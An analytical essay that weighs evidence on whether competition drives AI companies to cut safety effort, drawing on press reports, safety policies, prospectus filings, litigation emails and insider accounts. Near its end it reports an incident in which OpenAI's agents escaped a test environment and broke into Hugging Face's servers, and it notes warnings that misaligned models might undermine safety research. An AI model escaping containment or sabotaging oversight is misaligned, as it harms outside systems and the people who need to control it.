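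The evidence about safety effort is mixed. Google set up a fast-track review for AI projects and reassigned staff, including some from its Trust and Safety department. Pichai said the faster review was a way to remove bottlenecks and that Google's commitment to safety was unwavering. He also said Google had deliberately released one of its smaller models. Staff who move from Trust and Safety to a new product may spend their time making it safer, so the reassignment alone doesn't show that Google cut its safety effort.

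The hosts also asked about the open letter, published that week, in which Russell and others had called for a six-month pause. Kevin Roose suggested that Pichai could just email his engineers. Pichai replied, "but if others aren't doing that", and added that there was no effective way to pause without governments. He seems to have meant that a pause by Google would achieve little, not that it would hurt Google too much, so his reply probably isn't an example of the fifth claim, though it sounds like one. The reply was also convenient for him, and many chief executives who simply didn't want to pause would have said the same.

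### OpenAI's code red

On 1 December 2025, two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman sent a memo declaring a code red at OpenAI. The reporting was unusually well sourced. *The Information* and the *Wall Street Journal* each viewed the memo, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ Alert in Face of Increasing Google Gemini Threat*. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cited its own sources and credited *The Information* with reporting the story first. Its web address still contains "information-says", so it probably began as a summary of that report and became partly independent confirmation when Bloomberg's reporters found their own sources. Deep News' *Code Red Alert! OpenAI Halts Ad Business* (2025) refers to "an internal memo obtained today" without saying who obtained it. Several newsrooms read the memo, which is strong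 evidence that it is real, but their reports all describe the same document.

OpenAI's executives soon confirmed the code red and played it down. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told a Fortune conference that it was "a way of forcing company focus" and a standard business practice (Nolan (2025), *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to*). Altman told Kantrowitz, in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*, that code reds were "relatively low stakes, somewhat frequent". He also said that DeepSeek had prompted one earlier in the year and that it was good to be "paranoid" when a competitive threat emerged. Okemwa, in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI has declared 'code red' multiple times this year*, reported that Altman expected one or two a year "for a long time" and that past ones had lasted six to eight weeks.

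Both men had reason to make the alarm sound routine, since OpenAI was hoping to raise another $100 billion. Even so, Altman's account is better evidence than the leak that OpenAI felt competitive pressure. The leak revealed a single emergency, which might have been unusual, but Altman said on the record that the company habitually reacts to rivals.

Newcomer's *OpenAI Code Red*, a podcast episode about the memo, raised the possibility that the urgency was "performative", part of a story in which Altman turns the company around. That is a fair worry about any memo likely to leak. But Altman also delayed OpenAI's advertising plans, which suggests the urgency was real, because people rarely put off revenue their company needs just for show.

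The memo is much weaker evidence that rivals made OpenAI faster overall. Altman moved people onto ChatGPT's speed, reliability and personalization by slowing other projects, including autonomous agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Someone worried about a race to AGI might think agents mattered more. Okemwa describes GPT-5.2 as OpenAI's response to Gemini 3, but Goldman reports that Altman had already promised in the memo to release a new model the following week. OpenAI must have nearly finished that model before the code red began, although it may have brought the release forward. The reported contents of the memo don't concern safety testing, so the memo should not count as evidence that competition reduced that testing.

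### A percentage with no source

Press stories can usually be traced to their origin, but a statistic can circulate without a traceable source. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference on AI risk, the research organization RAND estimated that competitive pressure had shortened safety evaluations by 40 to 60 percent across the major AI companies since 2023. This would be very valuable evidence for the fourth claim because it covers the whole industry and quantifies the effect.

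The wiki links the sentence to a RAND page, but its tags for that page include authoritarianism and digital repression. According to a note on one copy of the wiki, the linked report is about competition with Russia. It appears to be *Extending Russia*, a 2019 RAND study for the U.S. Army, which can't contain an estimate of what has happened since 2023.

The figure has nevertheless spread within the wiki. The stored data for Longterm Wiki's *AI Development Racing Dynamics* includes it, without mentioning RAND, in a field called "llmSummary", which suggests that a language model wrote the summary. A related page, *Racing Dynamics*, has a table of how many weeks companies spent on four kinds of safety work before and after ChatGPT, and cites RAND's "independent estimate" as corroboration. But the table's stated source is an "existing knowledge base page", apparently another page of the same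 wiki. If that page is one of those containing the RAND sentence, the corroboration is circular.

The table gives reductions of 68 to 87 percent, all above the 40 to 60 percent range that supposedly confirms them. Some of the arithmetic is also wrong. The table lists a reduction of 68 to 70 percent for initial safety evaluations, which fell from 12–16 weeks to 4–6 weeks, but going from 12 weeks to 4 is a cut of 67 percent, and from 16 to 6 is a cut of 62.5 percent.

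Someone at RAND may have made such an estimate elsewhere. Until somebody produces the document, the figure shouldn't count as evidence for or against the claim that testing got shorter. A reader could have become suspicious without opening any links, by asking how anyone would know. RAND would have needed the number of weeks each major company spent on testing before and after 2023. The companies do not routinely publish that, and the Financial Times needed eight people to get a rough answer for one of them.

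## What do companies' own disclosures show?

Frontier AI companies publish safety policies, though they may keep their testing schedules private. Their executives write essays, file documents with regulators and answer investors' questions, and lawsuits sometimes reveal what these executives wrote to one another in private. Readers of these sources know who is speaking, which they often don't with press reports, but the speaker usually gains something by being believed.

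### Safety policies that depend on rivals

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a voluntary set of rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, explains that in the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with a list of protections Anthropic plans to adopt whatever other companies do, and a list of stronger measures that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to following alone.

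Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and the company still listed it as current in early December. In it, Anthropic attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to improve its protections while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. This is the fifth claim, in the sense that one company's restraint does little for the world. But Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen". The policy is therefore good evidence of what Anthropic's leaders fear, but hardly any evidence that rivals had already forced the company to lower its protections.

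Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons when it announced version 3.0: its tests were too ambiguous to prove that a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to achieve the protections for the most capable models. It did not list pressure from rivals. Its example for the third reason was a RAND security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND calls that standard "currently not possible", so even a company with no rivals would fail to meet it.

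In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had introduced its existing protections, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons, unilaterally and "at reasonable costs". This statement counts against any general claim that competition makes safety measures too costly for a company to adopt alone, and it deserves more trust than the rest of the announcement because it weakens Anthropic's case for dropping the old promise.

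The idea was not new in 2026. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic had already said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 therefore probably doesn't show that competition suddenly became fiercer that winter.

The more interesting part of version 3.4 is an appendix in which Anthropic ties its own pace to its competitors. The commitments to delay apply to models that could replace its entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress:

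- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if it has to.

A further commitment, to try to match a rival's better protections where the cost is similar, does not necessarily involve any delay.

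The appendix contains no firm commitment for the case that worries people most, in which several companies are level and one is careless. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider pausing" in cases the appendix doesn't cover. Uncertainty also favors continuing, since a company seldom has clear evidence about its rivals' unreleased models. Still, Anthropic has written that it would hold back for safety if it had a secure lead, and that this obligation would end when the lead did. This is about as close as a company can come to saying that rivals will make it move faster, which is the third claim applied to its own future. But it is a promise about a hypothetical situation, and it will be much stronger evidence if that situation arises and people can see what Anthropic does.

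Some of the policy's less prominent wording may be more revealing, because it wasn't written to persuade the public. In explaining why it publishes safety goals, Anthropic says that the work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". This is modest support for the fourth claim, because Anthropic admits that competition and safety work can conflict but doesn't say which usually wins.

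Anthropic has also committed to explaining its reasoning if it judges that the risk from AI across the industry is high and goes ahead partly because its own models add little to that risk. Its regular risk reports must then compare its models and protections with competitors' and explain how the comparison affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's independent trust must approve the report. Such a report, if published, would be evidence about a particular decision, which a general policy can't provide.

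OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a similar clause. OpenAI wrote that if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It set four conditions: it would first rigorously confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

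The last condition does not prevent a gradual decline. Suppose Halden, the invented company from earlier, always tests for one week longer than its least careful rival. If the rival goes from eight weeks to four, Halden can go from nine to five and still be the more careful of the two. Only the condition about overall risk limits this decline, and it does so weakly if every company reasons that its own small change makes little difference.

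The clause is decent evidence that OpenAI feels pressure from rivals, because a company that expected none would have little reason to write it. It is not evidence that OpenAI has reduced its safety effort, since a company can keep an exception for years without using it. But OpenAI has promised to acknowledge publicly if it invokes the clause. If it did, it would be attributing a change in its safeguards to a rival's conduct, which would be the kind of evidence required for the fourth claim.

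### What executives say in public

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the new policy to TIME more bluntly than the policy does. He said the company no longer felt that unilateral commitments made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*).

Anthropic lost some goodwill by dropping the promise. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that this broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Kaplan's explanation is evidence that the company felt pressure, and he may well have meant every word. But the lost goodwill doesn't add much evidence that he was sincere, because people were reacting to the decision, not to his explanation of it. The explanation probably won back some goodwill, since "Our competitors left us no choice" is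 one of the less embarrassing reasons a company can give for abandoning a safety promise.

A few statements in Dario Amodei's two essays on pacing are harder to explain as excuses. In September 2026, he wrote that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying their dangers. If that was really his view, rivals were not the main reason he opposed a pause in those years, and Anthropic might have moved at much the same pace without them. That would make it harder for anyone, including Anthropic, to attribute the company's whole history to competition.

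In November, Amodei wrote that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic justifies building dangerous technology by arguing that a careful company at the frontier can improve the others' behavior. Amodei was acknowledging a drawback of that strategy, and he had little to gain by doing so. His remark is evidence of race dynamics in which Anthropic is a cause of the pressure as well as subject to it.

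He also said that Anthropic had "at many points" given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead to act on its mission. That statement flatters the company, so it needs checking against particular cases. If it is true, it counts against the strong form of the fifth claim, because a company that has repeatedly given up revenue and was still doing well enough to plan a stock market listing evidently has room for some restraint.

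The obvious objection to the essays is that a leader gains when everyone slows down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slower pace, Anthropic was winning the AI race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Limits on the rate of progress could preserve its lead. Yet Karpf agrees "absolutely" that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom; he objects to letting the industry police itself. This distinction is sensible because Amodei's interest in a particular remedy is a reason to examine that remedy carefully, but it doesn't show that his diagnosis is wrong.

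### Prospectuses and earnings calls

A company must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, before it can sell shares to the American public. Anthropic filed its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), on 26 October. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic's was the second giant AI listing of the year. SpaceX, which had bought Musk's xAI, listed in June, and observers expected OpenAI to follow in 2027.

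A prospectus has a long section of "risk factors", in which the company lists what could go wrong. The State of AI, a news site, argues that Anthropic's warnings there are more meaningful than its earlier ones because a prospectus exposes the company to legal liability. By the site's account, Anthropic's earlier talk of existential risk had little downside for the company and was even good for its brand.

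Investors who lose money can sue over a risk the company left out or played down, but they have little reason to sue over one it exaggerated. Lawyers drafting the risk factors section therefore include every risk they can think of, and much of the result is boilerplate, standard wording reused from one filing to the next. Nearly every technology company tells investors that it faces intense competition, and it would do so whether or not its executives worried about rivals. The likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, which makes the statement very weak evidence of competitive pressure. The SEC has tried to discourage generic warnings, and since 2020 its rules have required companies to put them under a separate heading at the end of the section. But the SEC does not vouch for a prospectus, as the cover of Anthropic's states.

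The length of the risk factors section is no better as evidence. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risk factors in Anthropic's filing, against 15,600 in Meta's when it went public. That length is not a good measure of how dangerous AI is, because the second-longest section, at 50,400 words, came from Quantinuum, a quantum computing company.

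The unusual passages are more informative than the standard ones. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that people inside the company share the concern. Anthropic also warned that its models, which increasingly perform its safety research, could undermine that research if they are misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. These warnings are not standard language in software companies' filings. But they describe dangers of the technology, which a company could face without any competitors.

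*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the company's filing, has the most useful material on competition. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic's core plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. He also concludes that Anthropic will host outside evaluators regardless of what others do, but will carry out the rest of its "pacing" program only if the whole industry joins in.

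A company that says it plans to automate AI research, and warns that rivals will win if it doesn't, is being far more specific than one that says "we face intense competition". The statement is good evidence that the company feels pressure, and it concerns the kind of research that Amodei wants to slow down. Some of it is probably also salesmanship, since investors in an AI company like to hear that it will pursue the most valuable research as fast as anyone.

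Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic also played down to investors how much it would sacrifice for safety. There would have been reason to play this up in an essay written for the public about six weeks earlier. Comparing what a company tells two audiences with opposite wishes is a useful check, because a statement made to both is unlikely to be meant just to please one. Anthropic's reluctance to slow down very far alone appears in its safety policy, Amodei's essays and the prospectus.

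The figures in the filing are evidence about whether Anthropic could slow down alone, and the company has much less freedom in reporting figures than in describing itself. According to Mowshowitz, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it, with a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. A delay of a few months would not bankrupt the company. But it had also committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. It will owe that money whether or not its next model is ready, so it has a strong reason to keep revenue growing, and would have it even without rivals. An observer who saw only that Anthropic was moving fast could easily mistake this pressure for competition.

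Anthropic's cover page makes it less convincing to argue that shareholders would punish the company for slowing down. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. An independent trust can generally elect a majority of the board, and a company controlled by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, so outside shareholders could not vote the directors out for being too cautious. They could still sell their shares, which would matter to a company that has to raise more money.

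Executives of listed companies also speak to investors every three months on earnings calls, where a false statement can bring a lawsuit. On Alphabet's call in July 2024, Sundar Pichai said that the risk of investing too little in AI was dramatically greater than the risk of investing too much. His statement supports the claim that companies see large rewards in moving fast, and perhaps that Google's leaders felt pressure. But analysts wanted to know why Google was spending so much, so he needed to justify the spending. Investors rarely ask how many weeks a safety test took, so the calls are poor evidence about safety effort.

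### Messages that lawsuits brought to light

Companies involved in lawsuits have to hand over internal messages, and some of these become public. The messages are valuable because most were not written for the public.

In May 2015, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email later surfaced in Musk's lawsuit. OpenAI didn't exist yet, so the fear that Google would get there first cannot have come from commercial pressure on the company. People can therefore feel they are in a race for reasons unrelated to profit.

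An email from Microsoft supports a stronger conclusion. In June 2019, chief technology officer Kevin Scott wrote to chief executive Satya Nadella and Bill Gates that he was very worried about how far Microsoft had fallen behind Google in training large AI models. Nadella forwarded the message to the finance chief to explain why he wanted to do the OpenAI deal, and Microsoft announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI the following month. The email became public through the US government's antitrust case against Google. It is unusually good evidence for the third claim because Nadella himself connects his decision to invest with fear of a particular rival. Nothing in it suggests, though, that Microsoft cut any safety work.

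*Kadrey v. Meta*, a copyright case that a group of writers brought in 2023, produced internal Meta messages about training AI models. In October 2023, Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led Meta's work on generative AI, told a researcher that the goal had to be GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and that Meta needed to learn to "win this race". In another document, a Meta employee argued that the company needed LibGen, a library of pirated books, to match the best models, and added that, according to word of mouth, OpenAI and the French company Mistral were using it too.

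This comes closer to the fourth claim than anything in the safety policies does. Someone proposed taking a risk that the company might otherwise have avoided, and cited rivals' conduct as a reason. But the risk was legal, so the proposal is weak evidence that the same people shortened tests for dangerous capabilities. The belief about rivals also came from gossip, though even a false rumor can create real pressure inside a company.

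The main weakness of these messages as evidence is that lawyers chose them. The authors' lawyers had every reason to quote Meta's most damaging messages and no reason to quote one in which a manager postponed a launch. A striking message shows that someone held a view at the time, but not how common that view was. Managers in every industry also write things like "Win this race." These problems matter less for the Microsoft email, because readers can check it against what the company did next.

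### Is "we cannot slow down alone" an admission or an excuse?

People tend to believe a statement that could harm the person who makes it. American courts apply this idea through the hearsay exception for statements against interest, Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3). If the speaker is unavailable to testify, a court can admit a statement so damaging to the speaker's finances or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it was true.

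A company that says "We cannot slow down alone" might seem to be making an admission against its own interest. It is admitting that it sells something it considers too dangerous to build at the current speed. This may put off customers, and a future plaintiff could quote it in court. It can also hurt the company politically. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors its safety positions might bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action".

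But a company also benefits from making this statement, since nobody blames a company for failing to do the impossible. The statement also helps it lobby for rules it may have helped write, which may hold back its competitors if they take effect while it is ahead. Talk of danger can also serve as advertising, because a product that might threaten humanity sounds very powerful.

The Supreme Court dealt with a mixture like this in *Williamson v. United States* (1994). Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a man's rental car. He admitted transporting it but said it belonged to Williamson. The Court held that the exception covers only the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. People who confess often mix truth with falsehood, and a statement that blames someone else is no more credible for being part of a confession.

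These statements can also be judged one claim at a time. "Our pace is riskier than we would like" goes against the company's interest, which makes it somewhat more believable, though its advertising value offsets some of that. "Our rivals are the reason" shifts the blame, so it needs separate support. "Only an industry-wide rule would help" is a policy proposal, and readers should judge it on its merits. Most of the claims about competition are in the second part, and the company's candor about danger doesn't make them more credible.

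A company that sincerely feels competitive pressure and one that uses it as an excuse would say much the same thing in public, but they should behave differently in a few situations. The most informative would be one in which the company is no longer under pressure from rivals. If Anthropic gained a clear lead and then delayed its next model, as its appendix requires, that would suggest that rivals had been setting its pace. If it instead kept deciding that the evidence of its lead wasn't clear enough, the pressure would look more like an excuse. Private messages could also help, because managers who feel constrained should complain to one another about having to launch early, while those who simply want to launch should discuss revenue and mention competitors mainly when drafting public statements.

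It would also help to know which rules a company supports even though they would hurt it. A leader that asks for a cap on everyone's progress may be protecting its lead, but it is harder to be cynical about one that asks for inspectors with the power to delay its own next release. Another test is whether a company's message stays the same when its fortunes change. If it calls for restraint only when it is ahead, the call is mostly evidence of its market position. None of these tests is decisive, partly because an executive can sincerely believe in a constraint that is also profitable to talk about.

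### Why competitors may not believe a warning

Rival companies also have reason to doubt each other's disclosures. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, analyzes a race between two labs, each with a private system for detecting dangers. Each lab decides whether to take on a costly safety project and whether to show the other its evidence. A warning can look like manipulation because the lab that sends it may benefit if the other slows down.

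An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a lab thinks there is a 20% chance that a certain kind of model is dangerous. Its rival would send a warning 90% of the time if the danger were real and 10% of the time if it were not. After a warning, the lab should raise its estimate to 69%:

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.9}{0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 0.69$$

Now suppose the rival would gain so much from a delay that it would also send the warning in 70% of cases where there is no danger. The same warning should then raise the estimate only to 24%, even if the rival is telling the truth. If the lab can check the evidence and catches four out of five false warnings, a warning that passes the check raises the estimate to about 62%.

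The paper similarly concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself. It also finds that a lab that discloses selectively to make a danger look worse can undermine trust in the evidence the labs share. It describes a trap in which labs, afraid of falling behind, require too high a level of risk before they act, so even a compelling warning does not produce coordinated action. Both labs could then say truthfully that they would not slow down alone, and each could reasonably suspect the other of saying so to gain an advantage.

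*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models a lab that can warn others only after seeing verifiable evidence of a dangerous capability, so its warning also reveals that its research is going well. When that evidence is a strong enough sign of a competitive threat, the rival sometimes makes its next investment sooner. The lab can therefore lose part of its lead by issuing a warning, even when everyone believes it. This risk makes a detailed, checkable warning closer to a statement against interest than a general remark about racing, which reveals nothing to competitors. It also makes a company's silence about a danger poor evidence that it has found none.

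Both models concern warnings about the technology, and neither covers whether companies are honest about why they are moving fast, but the point about verification applies there too. Amodei wants every frontier company to give outside evaluators access like an employee's, so they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Anthropic has begun to do this. These evaluators might be able to see whether a test ended early, and perhaps whether the managers who ended it were talking about a competitor.

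## How much weight can private conversations and insider accounts bear?

Few outsiders can watch managers decide when to launch a model, so most depend on people who have talked to the managers or used to work for them.

Stuart Russell drew on private conversations in his deposition for *Musk v. Altman* on 2 December 2025. PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes him as saying that he talks with a lot of people and has "not heard anyone say anything to contradict this view". PC Gamer takes "this view" to be that competition could lead to catastrophe, but it doesn't print the question Russell was answering. Russell's example was Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who he said shared the worry and felt caught in "a race that they couldn't pull out of".

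Russell was reporting a remark by one executive and a lack of disagreement from everyone else. The remark is much better evidence.

### What Hassabis could know and what Russell could remember

Hassabis is best placed to know whether he feels pressure. Even he would find it harder to know whether his company could leave the race, because that depends on how customers, investors and rivals would respond. Google DeepMind also belongs to Alphabet, so Hassabis can't withdraw it from the race on his own authority. "Couldn't pull out" might mean that Google would suffer in the market, or only that his superiors at Alphabet would not allow it.

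Russell was under oath, which discourages lying, but he could still misremember. People tend to remember the gist of a conversation and forget the wording. In 1981 the psychologist Ulric Neisser compared John Dean's Senate testimony about Watergate with White House recordings of the same meetings. Dean had many details wrong, but he was right that there was a cover-up and that President Nixon knew about it.

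The gist of Russell's account is enough to support the second of the five claims, that the people in charge feel pressure. The fifth claim, that no company can slow down alone, depends on Hassabis's exact words. If Hassabis said that pulling out would achieve nothing, Russell could honestly have remembered him saying he "couldn't". The quoted answer is also undated, and a remark from 2016 would describe a very different industry from one made in 2025.

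Hassabis has suggested something similar in public. In early 2026, Semafor reported that he and Anthropic's Dario Amodei had both recently suggested that no single company could slow development without regulation. Russell therefore probably didn't misunderstand him badly. But the public statement also makes the private remark less valuable as evidence, because readers could have learned most of it from the news. A private remark is most informative when it differs from the speaker's public position. The agreement between the two statements also doesn't show that Hassabis is right about Google's options.

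### Who disagrees with a famous critic to his face?

Russell had publicly called for a pause in 2023, so anyone who discussed AI risk with him knew what he thought. Executives who shared his worries had a reason to seek him out, and those who found him alarmist could avoid him. An executive who met him could also tell him that he was right but that the company couldn't stop, which was both a friendly and a convenient thing to say.

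People can say different things about Russell's concerns in different settings. The Decoder notes that Sam Altman and Russell both signed a 2023 statement calling it a global priority to reduce the risk of extinction from AI. OpenAI's lawyers later tried to keep Russell's testimony from the jury.

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose Russell has discussed the subject with $n = 20$ executives, and compare two possibilities: either every executive in the industry shares his view, or half of them reject it. In the second case, let $d$ be the proportion of dissenters among the executives he actually meets, and $s$ the chance that a dissenter tells him so. If the conversations are independent, hearing no disagreement has this likelihood ratio in favor of the first possibility:

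$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{1}{(1 - ds)^{n}}$$

- If he meets a fair sample ($d = 0.5$) and dissenters usually speak up ($s = 0.8$), the ratio is about 27,000.
- If he meets a fair sample but dissenters nearly always stay polite ($s = 0.02$), it is about 1.2.
- If dissenters are frank but mostly avoid him ($d = 0.05$, $s = 0.8$), it is about 2.3.

So the silence is strong evidence only if people who disagreed would have met Russell and told him. Even a ratio of 27,000 would show only that executives agree with one another, and they could all be wrong about how their market works.

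Some insiders dispute related claims when asked directly, as Zico Kolter of OpenAI's board did at the trial. Russell's quoted answer doesn't show whether he ever asked an executive for reasons to doubt his view. Executives' silence would be more informative if he had.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how people without specialist knowledge can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. He listed five kinds of evidence they might use:

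1. the arguments each expert gives
2. whether other experts agree
3. how third parties rate the experts, including their formal credentials
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. their track records

Novices usually can't judge technical arguments directly. Goldman suggests they can still notice when one expert answers every objection and the other never manages to, and take this as a sign that the first has greater expertise. He warns against relying on quick, smooth answers, since well-coached witnesses give those too.

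Agreement between experts adds less evidence when their opinions aren't independent. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, so a thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone. Even an expert who isn't a blind follower adds nothing by agreeing with another if she is just as likely to echo him when he is wrong as when he is right. Russell and the executives he talks to have spent years reading the same arguments and attending the same meetings, so their opinions are unlikely to be independent.

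Russell's credentials are outstanding, but they are in computer science, which makes them a weaker guide to what happens in a boardroom.

To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He also mentions expert witnesses who testify regularly for one side and want to be hired again. Russell was a paid witness, although he had held his views long before Musk hired him. A bias shared by a whole field is harder to spot, because nobody in it stands out. AI safety researchers attract more money and attention when people think developers are reckless, and executives have their own reasons for saying that rivals leave them no choice.

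Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. People who can't predict an eclipse can still see whether an astronomer predicted it correctly. Listeners can check claims about AI companies in the same way. If a manager says in January that the company will cut a test short to beat a rival's launch, and it does so in March, listeners have a reason to trust that manager's next remark. The remark "They couldn't pull out" contains no prediction that precise.

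A later paper, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, casts doubt on whether novices can reliably reach better-justified judgments by assessing who is trustworthy. That pessimism seems more reasonable for technical disputes than for this one. Anyone could understand a calendar showing that a safety test ended three weeks early, but it is hard to get to see one. So many claims about racing call for an eyewitness. Goldman, who also discusses eyewitnesses, advises finding out whether they were there and whether they could see what happened.

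### A researcher who resigned

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the main stage of training a model, at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years before resigning from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In seven posts on X, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He wrote that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press, but that he hears the same people express fear in private.

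The fear Coxon describes, that AI could kill everyone, isn't by itself evidence of competitive pressure, because a person could have it while working for a company with no competitors. His evidence about competition is his statement that people at Anthropic are "locked in a race to get there first" because they believe nobody else will act responsibly. This is decent evidence that they feel pressure, since he worked among them. But the motive he describes isn't commercial, so they might feel the same pressure if Anthropic had no shareholders. He also doesn't say how much faster the pressure made Anthropic move, and as a pretraining researcher he may not have known how the board weighed a delay.

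Some of Coxon's colleagues backed him. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that colleagues called the thread "broadly accurate" and that Amodei agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". The colleagues could compare the thread with their own experience, so a few of their replies are better evidence than its 169 million views. But someone who calls the thread "broadly accurate" may still reject particular claims in it, and Amodei could have been agreeing about the danger and not the race.

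Coxon was due to testify before the New York City Council on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). A hearing is a better place than a thread to judge his account because council members can ask what he saw firsthand and the companies can reply.

### Three researchers OpenAI dismissed

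The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an incident in which its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident.

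OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term corporate interests.

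The two sides agree on more than the headlines suggest. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports Korbak's account that OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. Wang said she was told it was for accessing an executive's email. Both reasons concern the handling of information, as OpenAI says. The two sides disagree about whether the three broke the rules that applied at the time, and whether that was the real motive for firing them.

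*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, answered the allegations one by one. They wrote, for example, that Wang had access to the inbox for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove that access, and had reported accidentally opening a sensitive email within minutes of doing so. OpenAI gave no specifics. The researchers did better by Goldman's test, but an employer can have legal reasons for not discussing a dismissal, so OpenAI's silence is weaker evidence than a scholar's would be.

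None of this is much evidence of racing. The letter is about outside auditors, open discussion and whether people can monitor what advanced models do. It mentions a race once, quoting a senior colleague who wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorable architectures", meaning AI designs whose reasoning people can't follow. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to prevent this, and the letter says senior people at OpenAI supported the work. That suggests they wanted companies to hold back together on this question. "Near-term interests" might mean keeping up with Google, but it could equally mean avoiding lawsuits or leaks.

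Jan Leike complained that OpenAI put products ahead of safety, and Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying that he had long disagreed with the company's leaders about "core priorities". His complaint is similarly limited as evidence of competitive pressure, because a company can neglect safety for the sake of products even without rivals.

### Self-selection and risk

Insiders who speak publicly are not a random sample of staff, because any large company employs some people who think it is badly run, and reporters hear from them more than from contented employees. But speaking out can also cost insiders money. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he was prepared to give up shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth rather than promise not to criticize the company.

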